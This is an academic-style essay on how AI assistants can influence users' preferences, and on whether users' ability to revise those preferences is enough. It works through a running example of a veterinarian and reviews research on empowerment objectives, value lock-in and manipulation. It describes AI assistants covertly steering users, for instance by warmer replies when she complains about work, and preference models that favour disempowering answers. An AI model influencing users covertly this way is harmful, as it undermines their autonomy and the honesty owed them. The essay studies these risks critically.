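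The budget has a different problem. It measures how large and lasting an influence is, but not whether Ruth can revise the result. If the assistant moves her by five points and she stays there, those five points count again every month and use up 60 points of *B* in a year. A change she has examined and welcomes counts exactly as much as one she cannot revise. Kanwal and Tran also concede that comparison with no intervention is the wrong standard when a person's existing course already reflects harm, as in addiction or discrimination.

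*Epistemic integrity* requires that the AI not be expected to increase the factual errors in the beliefs that feed into a person's preferences. This would protect *j*, since Ruth can hardly judge soundly using false figures about pay. But somebody has to decide what counts as an error, and accurate information can still be one-sided. An assistant could make Ruth's beliefs more accurate at every step by correcting them about injuries, debt and suicide among vets, yet never mention how many vets love their work.

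*Empowerment under uncertainty* comes closest to revisability. When the AI is unsure what a person wants, or her preferences conflict or keep changing, it should keep her practical options open. Kanwal and Tran add that it must also preserve her capacity to form new beliefs and preferences, but they give no formula for this. Making the protection depend on uncertainty also leaves a loophole, because an assistant that has made Ruth more predictable will be less uncertain about what she wants, and so will have less reason to protect her ability to want something else.

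### Training AI to keep people's options open

Machine learning has a measure of empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined in 2005 as the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about the state that follows. Someone who can reliably bring about any of *k* outcomes has log₂ *k* bits of empowerment. Ruth would have two bits if she were certain to get whichever of four jobs she chose, and none if a lottery assigned the jobs, because her choice would then make no difference.

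*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training coding assistants. When a programmer writes routine code, the next few lines are easy to predict, so writing them herself gives her little influence over how the program turns out. An assistant can empower her by writing the predictable part and stopping where she has a decision to make.

To find those stopping points, the researchers cut programs off at random places and used a language model to estimate how likely each possible length of the original continuation was. They chose the longest continuation *x* for which

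−log *p*(*x* | the program so far) < η,

where *p* is the estimated probability and η is a threshold they set. They then trained the assistant to write that much and no more. Nobody had to rate its answers or tell it what the programmer was trying to do.

Eighteen people tried the assistant and an untrained version limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which, and 78% said they would rather use the empowering one. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person compared with 333), but people accepted a larger share of them (8.1% compared with 6.2%) and later deleted less of what they had accepted. In a separate test with an AI model in the programmer's role, the method nearly tripled the success rate on hard problems compared with ordinary imitation training.

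This is encouraging evidence that an assistant can leave decisions to people and still be useful. But the study was small, used only self-contained programming puzzles, and measured control over a program rather than over one's own preferences. The method might not carry over well to preferences, because the predictable parts of a person's life include habits that badly need questioning, while the predictable parts of code are usually just dull. If Ruth complains about work every evening, a system can easily predict that tomorrow she will say she wants to leave. An assistant that finished the thought for her would take away a chance to reconsider it.

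Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the 2005 measure does not clearly show whether people can achieve goals. A panel with a thousand buttons, each producing a different pattern of lights, would give someone about ten bits of empowerment, five times as much as Ruth gets from her choice of four jobs. Their alternative considers all the goals a person might have. For each possible goal *g*, *C*(*g*) is roughly the probability that she would achieve it if she had it, with a discount for delay. Her power is

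*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals and ζ is a number above 1 that favours reliable success. The paper suggests a value of 2. Ignoring delay, four careers that Ruth could be sure of entering give her log₂ 4, or two bits. Four careers at which she had only an even chance would give her log₂ (4 × 0.25), which is zero, the same as one certain career.

An AI using this measure would try to make sure that Ruth could succeed at whatever she might come to want, without needing to know what she wants now. Heitzig and Potham argue that it would therefore avoid irreversible changes and accept correction. Their paper is theoretical, and a companion paper is meant to test the approach.

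The measure would protect Ruth's ability to act on a change of mind, *c*, but not *r*, because *C*(*g*) is the chance that she would achieve a goal if she had it, however unlikely she is to adopt it. An assistant could ensure that she never again seriously considered staying a vet without lowering her score, as long as she would still succeed at staying if she wanted to. To cover revisability, the measure would also have to count how readily she would adopt a goal when she had good reason to.

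### When an assistant keeps people as they were

An AI can also obstruct revision by sticking too closely to what someone used to want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates this with 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. It represents a person's values as a point *V*, the assistant's estimate of those values as *M*, and the values that would suit the person's current circumstances as *E*. At each step, experience moves *V* towards *E*, while the assistant pulls *V* towards *M*. The assistant also updates *M* towards *V*, but *M* is a running average of the person's past values, so it lags behind *V*.

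For one person in steadily changing circumstances, ignoring other people and random variation, her values eventually trail behind *E* by

*v*(α + λ) / (λ*w*).

Here *v* is how fast circumstances change, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of her, and *w* is how fast she learns from experience. With the paper's default values (*v* = 0.002, α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), the gap is 0.08. Without the pull it would be 0.04, so the assistant doubles it. If α rises to 0.5, the gap grows to 0.24, but it returns to 0.08 if λ also rises to 0.5.

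Sudden changes are worse. In one simulation, circumstances shifted sharply after 30 steps. People whose assistants pulled weakly adapted soon afterwards. Those whose assistants pulled strongly remained badly adapted but kept using the assistants heavily, because people in the model judge an assistant by how well it matches their values rather than by how well those values serve them.

Tomašev and colleagues assume that assistants pull people towards their past values, so their simulation shows the effects of such a pull but not how strong the pull is in real life. Still, the mechanism is plausible. Ruth's assistant remembers what she said weeks ago. If she makes her first cheerful remark about work in months and the assistant reminds her how unhappy she has been, it makes her wish to leave a little harder to revise, even if the reminder is accurate. The same kind of memory could make the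 wish to stay harder to revise for someone who had always loved her job and was beginning, with good reason, to tire of it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that when a person's values no longer suit her circumstances, the assistant should weaken its influence on her and update its model of her faster. In their simulation, this frees people from their old values. But a real assistant would first have to know which values suit her circumstances, and that is often what she is trying to work out. The researchers themselves say that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. A more modest rule would be to treat a person's past statements as possibly out of date. The assistant could tell Ruth when she said something and ask whether it is still true, without needing a view on whether she should be a vet.

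### Disclosure, resets, prompts and other people

Companies can act before a better training objective is available. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes that an AI system designed to preserve agency should sometimes slow down, ask for confirmation, offer alternatives, intervene less or refer the user to a human. It also recommends reporting several measures of agency instead of a single score. Separate measures make sense because a low *r* and a low *c* call for different remedies. For example, having savings might help Ruth carry out a decision but wouldn't lead her to make one.

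Disclosure could raise *r* by giving her a reason to reconsider what she has come to want. Judging by the experiments on persuasion, it would have to be specific, such as a note that the assistant's replies had been longer and warmer on evenings when she talked about quitting. But she would get this note after she had adopted the wish, and disclosure has a weaker record at that stage.

Periodically wiping the assistant's memory would stop it from building on everything it knows about Ruth. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) found, in a mathematical model of advice, that frequent enough resets remove an AI's incentive to cultivate reliance but do not undo the effects of earlier steering. Ruth would still remember seven months of conversations that all pointed the same way. A reset could also make revision harder if it deleted her old messages, which are the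 best evidence of what she used to think. She would be better off if the assistant forgot the conversations and she kept a dated copy.

Prompts to reconsider act on *r* most directly and are easy to overdo. Suppose Ruth has ten important preferences, only one of which she has good reason to drop, and the assistant gets her to review them all. With the earlier values for *j* and *c*, and assuming she is as likely to misjudge a sound preference as an unsound one, she has a 0.72 chance of dropping the one she should, but can expect to drop 9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.62 of those she should keep. Constant prompting would leave her worse off than the occasional missed revision. It makes more sense to prompt her when something relevant has changed, such as her partner's retirement, or when she is about to do something she can't easily undo.

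It also matters who decides what the prompts are about. A company that sold retraining courses could ask every contented vet whether she had considered other careers and never ask an unhappy one whether she had considered staying. Each prompt would seem to support the user's autonomy. Ruth could guard against this by choosing in advance when to be prompted. For instance, she could ask the assistant to make her write out the case for staying before it helps her draft a resignation letter.

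Access to other sources can help with both reviewing and judging. An assistant could suggest that Ruth talk to the nurse who remembers her old complaints, or at least avoid making her feel that she has already discussed the matter enough. Of the four measures, this one depends least on the assistant being right about her or honest with her. Ruth may ignore the suggestion, and the company may not like it if she brings in more money by staying in the chat.

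### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents describing how their models should treat users. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI names human agency as one of five values, along with faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. OpenAI treats faithfulness as the foundation, which means that models should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value.

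Instructions are a less clear guide to what a person wants when her preferences change. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order a burger. Both instructions are hers, but if the assistant always follows the newest one, it can't help her keep to a decision, and if it always follows the oldest, she can never revise one. One possible compromise is for her to agree at the start that a new instruction takes effect the next day, so that she could still change her mind, but not on impulse.

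Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses users' agency partly through reliance, accepting the kinds that people would endorse on reflection. For example, a programmer may want working code without a lesson in how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other good sources of support. The constitution also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

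This fits Ruth's situation better than following instructions does, because she never instructed the assistant to change her career plans or replace the nurse. But endorsement on reflection has the same weakness here as in Kanwal and Tran's constraint. After seven months, Ruth might sincerely endorse her reliance on the assistant. If asked at the start whether she wanted to end up no longer seeking the nurse's opinion, she would probably have said no. Neither answer should automatically take priority, but a large gap between them is a good reason to look more closely.

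Training can also undermine a written policy. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like and which developers use to train assistants. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce several answers to each, and selected those the preference model scored highest. The model sometimes gave its highest score to an answer that could disempower the user even when a better one was available. The researchers suggest that training on people's immediate satisfaction may not be enough, and that preference models should explicitly reward empowerment.

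Collecting the ratings later would not solve this by itself. If a company asked Ruth for her rating after a year with the assistant, it would be training on something close to final reward, the objective under which the AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist even when it can take only one step. A better signal might be how carefully users reconsider a decision when they are away from the assistant, whether or not they change their minds.

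## What can be wrong with AI influence that people remain able to revise

Suppose the company behind Ruth's assistant ensures that people can still revise the preferences it influences. After seven months of conversation with it, Ruth wants to leave veterinary work, but she is as likely as ever to revise that wish if she ought to. She cannot complain that the assistant has trapped her, but she may have other complaints.

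### Trespass without damage

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your home while you are out and naps in your bed. He leaves everything as he found it and you lose nothing, but he has still wronged you, because it was up to you whether he slept there. Ripstein uses the case to argue against John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the state may restrict people's conduct only to prevent harm to others. He would replace it with a principle based on each person's sovereignty over her own affairs.

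The nap wrongs you even though it leaves you with nothing to undo. If secretly influencing someone's mind is the same kind of wrong, the company cannot excuse it by pointing out that Ruth can undo the effect, because that limits the damage and she was not complaining about damage.

Douglas (2025), in *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?*, makes a similar point about bodies. A doctor who secretly injects someone with a safe, effective vaccine infringes that person's right against bodily interference, even if the doctor has the best motives and the injection does only good. The doctor needs a justification, which stopping an epidemic might provide.

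A stranger needs permission to enter Ruth's house or touch her, but anyone who speaks to her affects her mind a little, and she could hardly live if they all had to ask first. So the objection can only be to particular means of influence. Douglas discusses two ways a neighbour could raise a man's stress hormones. She could truthfully tell him that a lion is loose nearby, or she could release a gas that stimulates his adrenal glands. The effect on his body may be the same, but only the gas seems to be a trespass.

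One explanation is that the warning works through processes that respond to reasons. If the man knew that his neighbour was a prankster, or that the lion was a tame cub, his hormones would probably rise less, whereas the gas would work whatever he knew. By this standard, accurate injury figures resemble the warning, while a tone that lowered Ruth's mood each evening resembles the gas.

Douglas sees a problem with this explanation. A woman wears perfume on a date, and it makes her companion feel attracted to her without giving him a reason to be. His response is insensitive to reasons, but few people would call the perfume a trespass. Douglas leaves the problem open but notes that the answer matters for computer games that give rewards at random and supermarkets that pump out the smell of bread.

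The assistant's warmth could be compared to the perfume, but people know that others wear perfume on dates, and the companion could ask about it. Ruth started using the assistant to write case notes and had no reason to expect that it would respond more warmly whenever she complained about her job. This suggests that it matters whether an influence is concealed, as well as how it works.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. They think its deeper harm is to autonomy, though it can also cost people money. Ruth is easiest to influence on evenings when she has put an animal down. If the company had tuned the assistant to be most sympathetic then, because she would be more likely to buy a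 retraining course, that would fit the definition closely.

Perhaps nobody planned this. The company may have trained the assistant on users' ratings, and the assistant may have learned to meet complaints with sympathy because tired people rated sympathy highly. This is less clearly manipulation, since no one targeted Ruth's weak moments. But a company that releases a product to millions of people without checking how it changes them has been careless, and people can object to that too.

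Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, defines covert influence more strictly. An influence on someone's preference is covert if it can explain the preference only while it is hidden from her. Colburn borrows an example in which a cinema flashes single frames advertising ice cream during a film. People leave wanting ice cream and believe they want it for its taste. If they learn about the frames, they may repudiate the desire, or they may find other reasons to want ice cream, which then explain the desire. Ordinary unnoticed causes don't count as covert, so Colburn need not condemn someone for wanting supper without having thought about why.

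It is unclear how much AI influence is covert in this sense. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a chatbot was about half as persuasive when people had read its instructions. Up to half of its effect may therefore have depended on concealment, though such a warning can also make people discount good arguments. The writing assistants that Williams-Ceci and her colleagues tested still influenced people who had been warned about the bias, so their influence may not have depended on concealment. But most of the writers did not believe that the suggestions had affected them, and the experiment cannot show whether the effect would have persisted if they had.

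Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn's argument does not show that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. Even if that is right, the cinema may still have acted badly. An influencer might wrong someone without giving her a defective preference, just as the sleeper in Ripstein's example wrongs you without damaging your bed.

### What Ruth does before she reconsiders

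Being able to revise a bad preference protects a person from keeping it, but she may act on it first. Ruth could sell her half of the practice in March and realise in May that she had only needed a new partner. She would have revised her wish, but the sale would still stand. Someone whom an assistant has talked into a hasty marriage can change her mind within a year, but divorce wouldn't undo the year she spent married or the birth of a child, if the couple had one.

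A small calculation shows how large this risk can be. In the illustration used for designing assistants, Ruth had a 0.36 chance each month of revising a wish that she had good reason to drop. Suppose she also has a 0.1 chance of resigning in any month in which she has not yet revised it. The chance that she resigns before revising is then

(0.64 × 0.1) / (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.1) ≈ 0.15.

So even if the assistant leaves her ability to revise the wish unchanged, she has roughly a one in seven chance of giving up her career for a wish she would later have dropped. If the assistant had cut the monthly chance of revision to 0.072, her chance of resigning before she dropped the wish would be 0.56. Being able to revise the wish helps a great deal, but how much it protects her depends on how soon she is likely to act.

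Acting on a preference can also make it harder to revise later. After resigning, Ruth would no longer see the animals that might have reminded her why she liked the work. She would have a motive to believe she had chosen well, and choice blindness experiments suggest that she would have little trouble producing reasons.

The company could answer that doing nothing is irreversible too. If Ruth was right to want to leave, she can't get back the months she stays at the practice, and an assistant that always advised delay would be responsible for some of that lost time. Adults also act on revisable preferences all the time, and nobody thinks a friend who encouraged a resignation is responsible for everything that followed.

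This answer is enough to reject a general ban on influencing people who might do something drastic, but it doesn't justify treating all decisions alike. Before urging Ruth to sell, a decent colleague who thought she should leave would ask whether she had considered working part-time. The colleague would also be more careful when advising her about the sale than about a holiday. Users may not be this careful on their own, since most people in the study by Luettgau and colleagues followed even high-stakes advice.

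The complaint here is about consequences, so it can be serious even when the method was faultless. Suppose the assistant told Ruth, openly and truthfully, that practices like hers were selling for unusually high prices, and pressed her to decide within the week. She might have a strong complaint about the deadline even if she had none about the information.

### The power to change her again

The company could alter the assistant overnight, without asking Ruth, in ways that by the summer would change what she wanted. This is true even if the company has never tried to influence her career and never intends to.

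The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people can be unfree because of what others have the power to do to them. One person dominates another, in his sense, if she can interfere in the other's choices as she likes, without having to answer for it. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master might never interfere, but the slave can act freely only while the master's good mood lasts. However kind the master is, the slave would become free only if their relationship changed.

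On this view, Ruth needs more than the ability to revise her preferences today. If she can do so only because the company has decided, for now, not to exploit what it knows about her, she depends on its goodwill. Anyone who wanted to change her mind could learn from seven months of conversations which arguments and moods had worked before.

People who do not share Pettit's view of freedom may still find this worrying. In *The Liberal Value of Privacy*, de Bruin (2010) uses a purely negative idea of freedom, on which only interference by other people makes a person less free. He argues that an invasion of privacy can harm someone's interest in liberty even when it leads only to potential interference, as in many cases of identity theft. He criticises courts that apply "no harm, no foul" when a company has lost people's data but no thief has used it yet. What Ruth has confided is at least as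 useful to a manipulator as her card number is to a thief.

One could object that none of this applies to someone who can still revise her preferences. If Ruth would recognise and drop any preference she had no good reason to keep, the company could not reshape her at will, because its changes would not last. The objection is partly right, since sound judgement does make a person harder to dominate.

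But revision removes only the preferences that a person has reason to drop, and incompatible preferences can each survive it. Ruth has good reasons both to leave the profession and to stay, so whichever wish she started with, she might examine it and soundly keep it. A company that could choose her starting wish would then decide whether she left, and she would never find a mistake to correct. Choices about careers, marriage, where to live and whether to have children are often like this, so a company could have this power over some of the largest decisions people make, even if they remain able to revise their preferences.

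The company might also point out that Ruth's sister, her partner and her oldest friend have power over her. So does any passer-by who could push her into the road. Pettit replies to the last example that the law punishes a passer-by who does this. Similar checks could apply to the company. It might have to publish changes to how its assistant responds to people in distress, or let auditors test the assistant. Ruth could take her conversation history to a competitor. These checks would not improve her skills of revision, but they would leave the company less free to do as it liked with her.

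Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, apply this kind of thinking to the use of AI and people's data to steer behaviour. They consider objections about privacy, exploitation and manipulation, and argue that each is more convincing when applied to the structure of such influence than to a single interaction between influencer and target. They think the underlying problem is legitimacy, meaning who may hold such power and on what terms. On this view, Ruth may not be able to identify any evening when the assistant wronged her, but she may still have reason to object that a company she cannot question has so much say in what people like her come to want.

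### Who does the work of revising

Ruth can object to a company that keeps giving her preferences she has to check, even if she is able to revise them. Her objection is similar to one she could make to a neighbour who tips a bag of leaves onto her lawn every night. He might reply, truthfully, that she is able to rake them up, but most people would think this doesn't answer her objection.

Checking an assistant's claims can take a lot of work. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) checked factual claims from 50 conversations between people and AI models, with a limit of 30 minutes per claim. If the assistant made ten such claims in an evening, Ruth could need up to five hours to check them as carefully, though the assistant would have produced them in seconds. The number of claims predicted persuasion in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so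 an assistant built to persuade would have good reason to make more of them.

A company can also test thousands of ways of phrasing a reply and keep the ones that work, while Ruth reviews her wish once, by herself, after a twelve-hour shift. People who are ill, bereaved or short of money have the least time for such reviews and may have the most to lose by skipping them. Two users can therefore be equally able to revise a preference in principle, even though it takes one of them far more effort.

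AI can also make the work easier. Ruth could ask an assistant to set out the case for staying, with sources, and have it in a minute. Costello and colleagues' tests of corrective conversations suggest that this kind of help can work. Meyers would add that people need to practise the skills of self-direction, so Ruth may benefit from an occasional reason to use them.

These points reduce the burden but don't decide who should bear it. Ruth would still be entitled to ask the neighbour to stop even if he offered to lend her a rake and remarked that raking was healthy. If a company is going to influence people's larger decisions, it is fairer for the company to do much of the checking in advance, for example by having the assistant give the other side of a question before Ruth asks.

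The objection is weak when the effort is small, though. Anyone who lives among other people constantly receives opinions they did not request, and having to spend a few extra minutes assessing one does not wrong them. The objection becomes serious when the work is heavy, when it never ends, or when the influencer profits because most people won't do it.

### When everyone can revise and everyone converges

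An influence that has little effect on Ruth could still have a large effect on her profession. Suppose that without AI, one in five unhappy vets would leave the profession within three years. With a popular assistant that makes leaving seem slightly more attractive to vets who have good reasons on both sides, three in five would leave. Each of them could revise the decision, and few would find an error in it, but farmers in some districts would no longer be able to find a vet.

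Convergence can also remove the people who prompt revision. Ruth benefits from a nurse who thinks differently about the job. If everyone at the practice came to share the assistant's view of work, Ruth would still have her skills but would hear fewer reasons to use them.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes how a whole population could converge on a false belief. Developers train models on what people say, the models influence people, and developers train the next models on what those people say. In the mathematical version, *N* − 1 people and one AI estimate the same unknown number. At each step, everyone makes a noisy measurement of it. The AI combines its estimate with everyone else's, and each person combines hers with the AI's.

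The people's mistake is to treat the AI as an independent source, when its estimate already contains theirs. Let *p*(*t*) be the confidence that one agent's own measurements justify by step *t*. Let *H*(*t*) be each person's confidence after listening to the AI, and *A*(*t*) the AI's confidence after listening to the people. The AI gives each person's estimate a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself. Then

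*H*(*t*+1) = *p*(*t*+1) + λ₂*A*(*t*), and

*A*(*t*+1) = *p*(*t*+1) + (*N* − 1)λ₁*H*(*t*).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

*H*(*t*+2) = *p*(*t*+2) + λ₂*p*(*t*+1) + (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂*H*(*t*).

Every two steps, a person's old confidence comes back to her multiplied by *k* = (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, and she counts it as new evidence. If *k* is below 1, the returning confidence fades and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If *k* is above 1, it grows exponentially while the real evidence grows only steadily, so the errors in the first few measurements are never corrected. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of settling on the true value. With 100 people and one AI, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to push *k* above 1. If both trust weights were 0.2, *k* would be 4.

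The same formula covers one person and a personal assistant, where *N* = 2 and *k* is λ₁λ₂. An assistant that trusted Ruth exactly as much as itself would therefore lock her in only if she trusted it more than she trusted herself. A large population can lock itself in with far less trust, although Qiu and colleagues note that people may give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

Everyone in the model keeps taking measurements and updating on them, so nobody has a closed mind in the usual sense. But they don't remain fully able to revise their beliefs. As their false confidence grows, each new measurement counts for less, until evidence makes almost no difference. They could recover if they learned that the AI had been repeating their own opinions and gave its opinions less weight. But they don't know where the AI's opinions came from, and they can't find out by examining their own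 beliefs more carefully.

The model also leaves out much that could prevent lock-in, such as fact-checking and whatever AI systems learn independently of people. It concerns an estimate with a right answer, but a preference might not have one. If so, the objection to a population converging on a preference would have to be about lost variety or about what the preference leads people to do.

Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions on one of four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority read all their opinions and broadcast a summary, and they updated their own. On every topic, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the mechanism can work with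 opinions in ordinary language. But copies of one small model, told to consult an authority, are likely to agree more readily than 100 human beings.

The evidence from real users is mixed. The researchers analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models over a year. They measured how varied the concepts in people's own messages were, concentrating on those related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards all three times that a new version of a model replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

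Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, and they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The data also show only what people typed to a chatbot, which is an indirect measure of what they value. Someone who stops discussing religion with GPT-4 may be discussing it with her priest. Not all later studies of assistants suggest that they make people more alike. In the 2026 simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, assistants pulled each person towards her own past values, which might keep people different while making each slower to change.

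Convergence is not always bad. Most people in most countries now agree that slavery is wrong, and that loss of variety is nothing to regret. People who converged for good reasons could defend their view to a newcomer and would still notice if circumstances changed. Convergence is most dangerous when the reasons are evenly balanced or the shared source is wrong, because then nobody is left who made the other choice and can report how it went.

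### How human influence compares

Ruth's parents, teachers and friends also changed what she wanted, usually without asking. A novel she read at eleven may have done more to make her a vet than any argument. A defender of the company can ask why it should meet a stricter standard than people do. If it is acceptable for people to shape one another's preferences as long as those preferences can still be revised, it may be unfair to demand more of an AI.

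People demand more of their friends than this defence implies. Suppose Ruth's oldest friend encouraged her to resign because he wanted to buy her share of the practice cheaply, and hid this from her. She could revise her wish to resign as soon as she found out, but she would still be right to be furious. People also expect a friend to take more care when advising them about marriage than about a haircut, and to do some of the checking himself. Revisability may be a fair limit on how deeply one person should influence another's mind, but honesty and care are separate requirements that apply to humans as well as AI.

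Some differences between humans and AI justify stricter rules for AI because they weaken the usual safeguards. Ruth knows roughly what her sister wants and can allow for it. Her sister can persuade a few dozen people in a lifetime, and other families have sisters with other opinions, so their influences tend to cancel out. One assistant can influence people in the same direction across millions of conversations. Ruth can also talk her sister out of things, but she has no comparable influence on the company. Other differences favour AI. A friend may be jealous, gossip about what Ruth says or grow tired of listening, and an honest assistant could give her better information than anyone she knows.

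People who make friends also accept that they will affect one another, but many users seem not to have consented to such influence from AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed short descriptions of how an AI model should behave, written by 1,500 English-speaking people in 75 countries. Of these, 265 (18%) objected to AI that was biased or tried to influence its users, and only 12 wanted it to exert influence. No other trait drew as many objections. Some people wanted AI to leave decisions to them, and others distrusted the companies, governments or designers behind it.

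The question did not mention influence, so the other respondents may not have thought of it. The researchers counted objections to bias and to influence together, and two people who sorted a sample of the answers agreed only moderately. Nobody asked whether influence would be acceptable if users could reverse it. A few people asked for influence without calling it that, including one who wanted AI to "always endeavour to encourage people to care about others". People may object less to influence itself than to influence towards ends they don't share.

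A second defence is that these objections all concern the influencer's conduct or the effects on society, and that none of them shows that Ruth's wish isn't hers. But whether the wish is hers and whether the influence was permissible are separate questions, so showing that the wish is hers doesn't show that the company was right to influence her as it did.

Colburn would resist the separation when influence is covert. In Colburn (2015), *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, preferences are authentic exactly when they have no covert explanation, and authentic preferences are the ones whose satisfaction makes a person's life go better. So if a hidden effect of the assistant's tone explains Ruth's wish to leave, the concealment counts against the wish as well as the company, and getting what she wanted would not in itself do her good. Leaving might still do her good in some other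 way, such as by letting her sleep.

Colburn's account of the cinema suggests how Ruth's wish to leave could become authentic. If she learns about the tone and finds that the dead animals and the unpaid bills are reason enough to leave, those reasons now explain her wish. A preference that covert influence has made inauthentic can therefore become authentic later, which fits the view that an implanted preference can become someone's own. This also gives Ruth a reason to want disclosure, even if she would make the same choice.

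### A child who cannot consider cruelty

Whether or not it is enough to leave people able to revise their preferences, it may not always be necessary. Suppose parents raise their daughter to find cruelty unthinkable, through their own example and their evident dismay when she pulls a cat's tail. As an adult, she could not torment an animal for fun if she tried. Her parents have given her a commitment she can't drop, largely without appealing to her reason. Most people would say they had done well, and few would deny that her kindness was her own.

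Weimer's treatment of Luther offers one way to reconcile her fixed aversion to cruelty for fun with a requirement of revisability. The requirement is that she would respond to a good reason to change if she met one. She will never meet one, because there is no good reason to be cruel for fun, so her aversion does not count against her. But this makes the requirement rather empty in her case, because she would pass even if her mind were so rigid on the subject that no reason could have moved it.

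A more useful question is how likely the preference is to need correcting. Suppose the daughter becomes a vet like Ruth. If her upbringing made only cruelty unthinkable, as her parents intended, she can set a dog's broken leg, and her aversion needs no revision. But if the aversion has spread to causing any pain, she may be unable to hold the dog still while it cries, and will leave it to suffer longer. She then has a good reason to change how she feels but can't act on it.

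The example also depends on everyone being confident that cruelty is wrong. Other parents have been just as confident that their children must never marry outside the faith or love someone of the same sex, and have tried to make those things unthinkable too. Parents cannot avoid shaping a child who has no settled values yet, so they must rely partly on their own judgement. But parents' record of misplaced confidence is a reason to make very few things unthinkable and to leave the child able to question the rest.

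An AI company has a weaker claim to do this to adults. If it secretly made Ruth incapable of cruelty through a hundred small adjustments to her evening conversations, it would not harm her and might help the animals. It would still need a justification, just as Douglas's doctor needs one for injecting a vaccine that does only good. Ruth already had her own views about cruelty, and the company could have discussed them with her openly.
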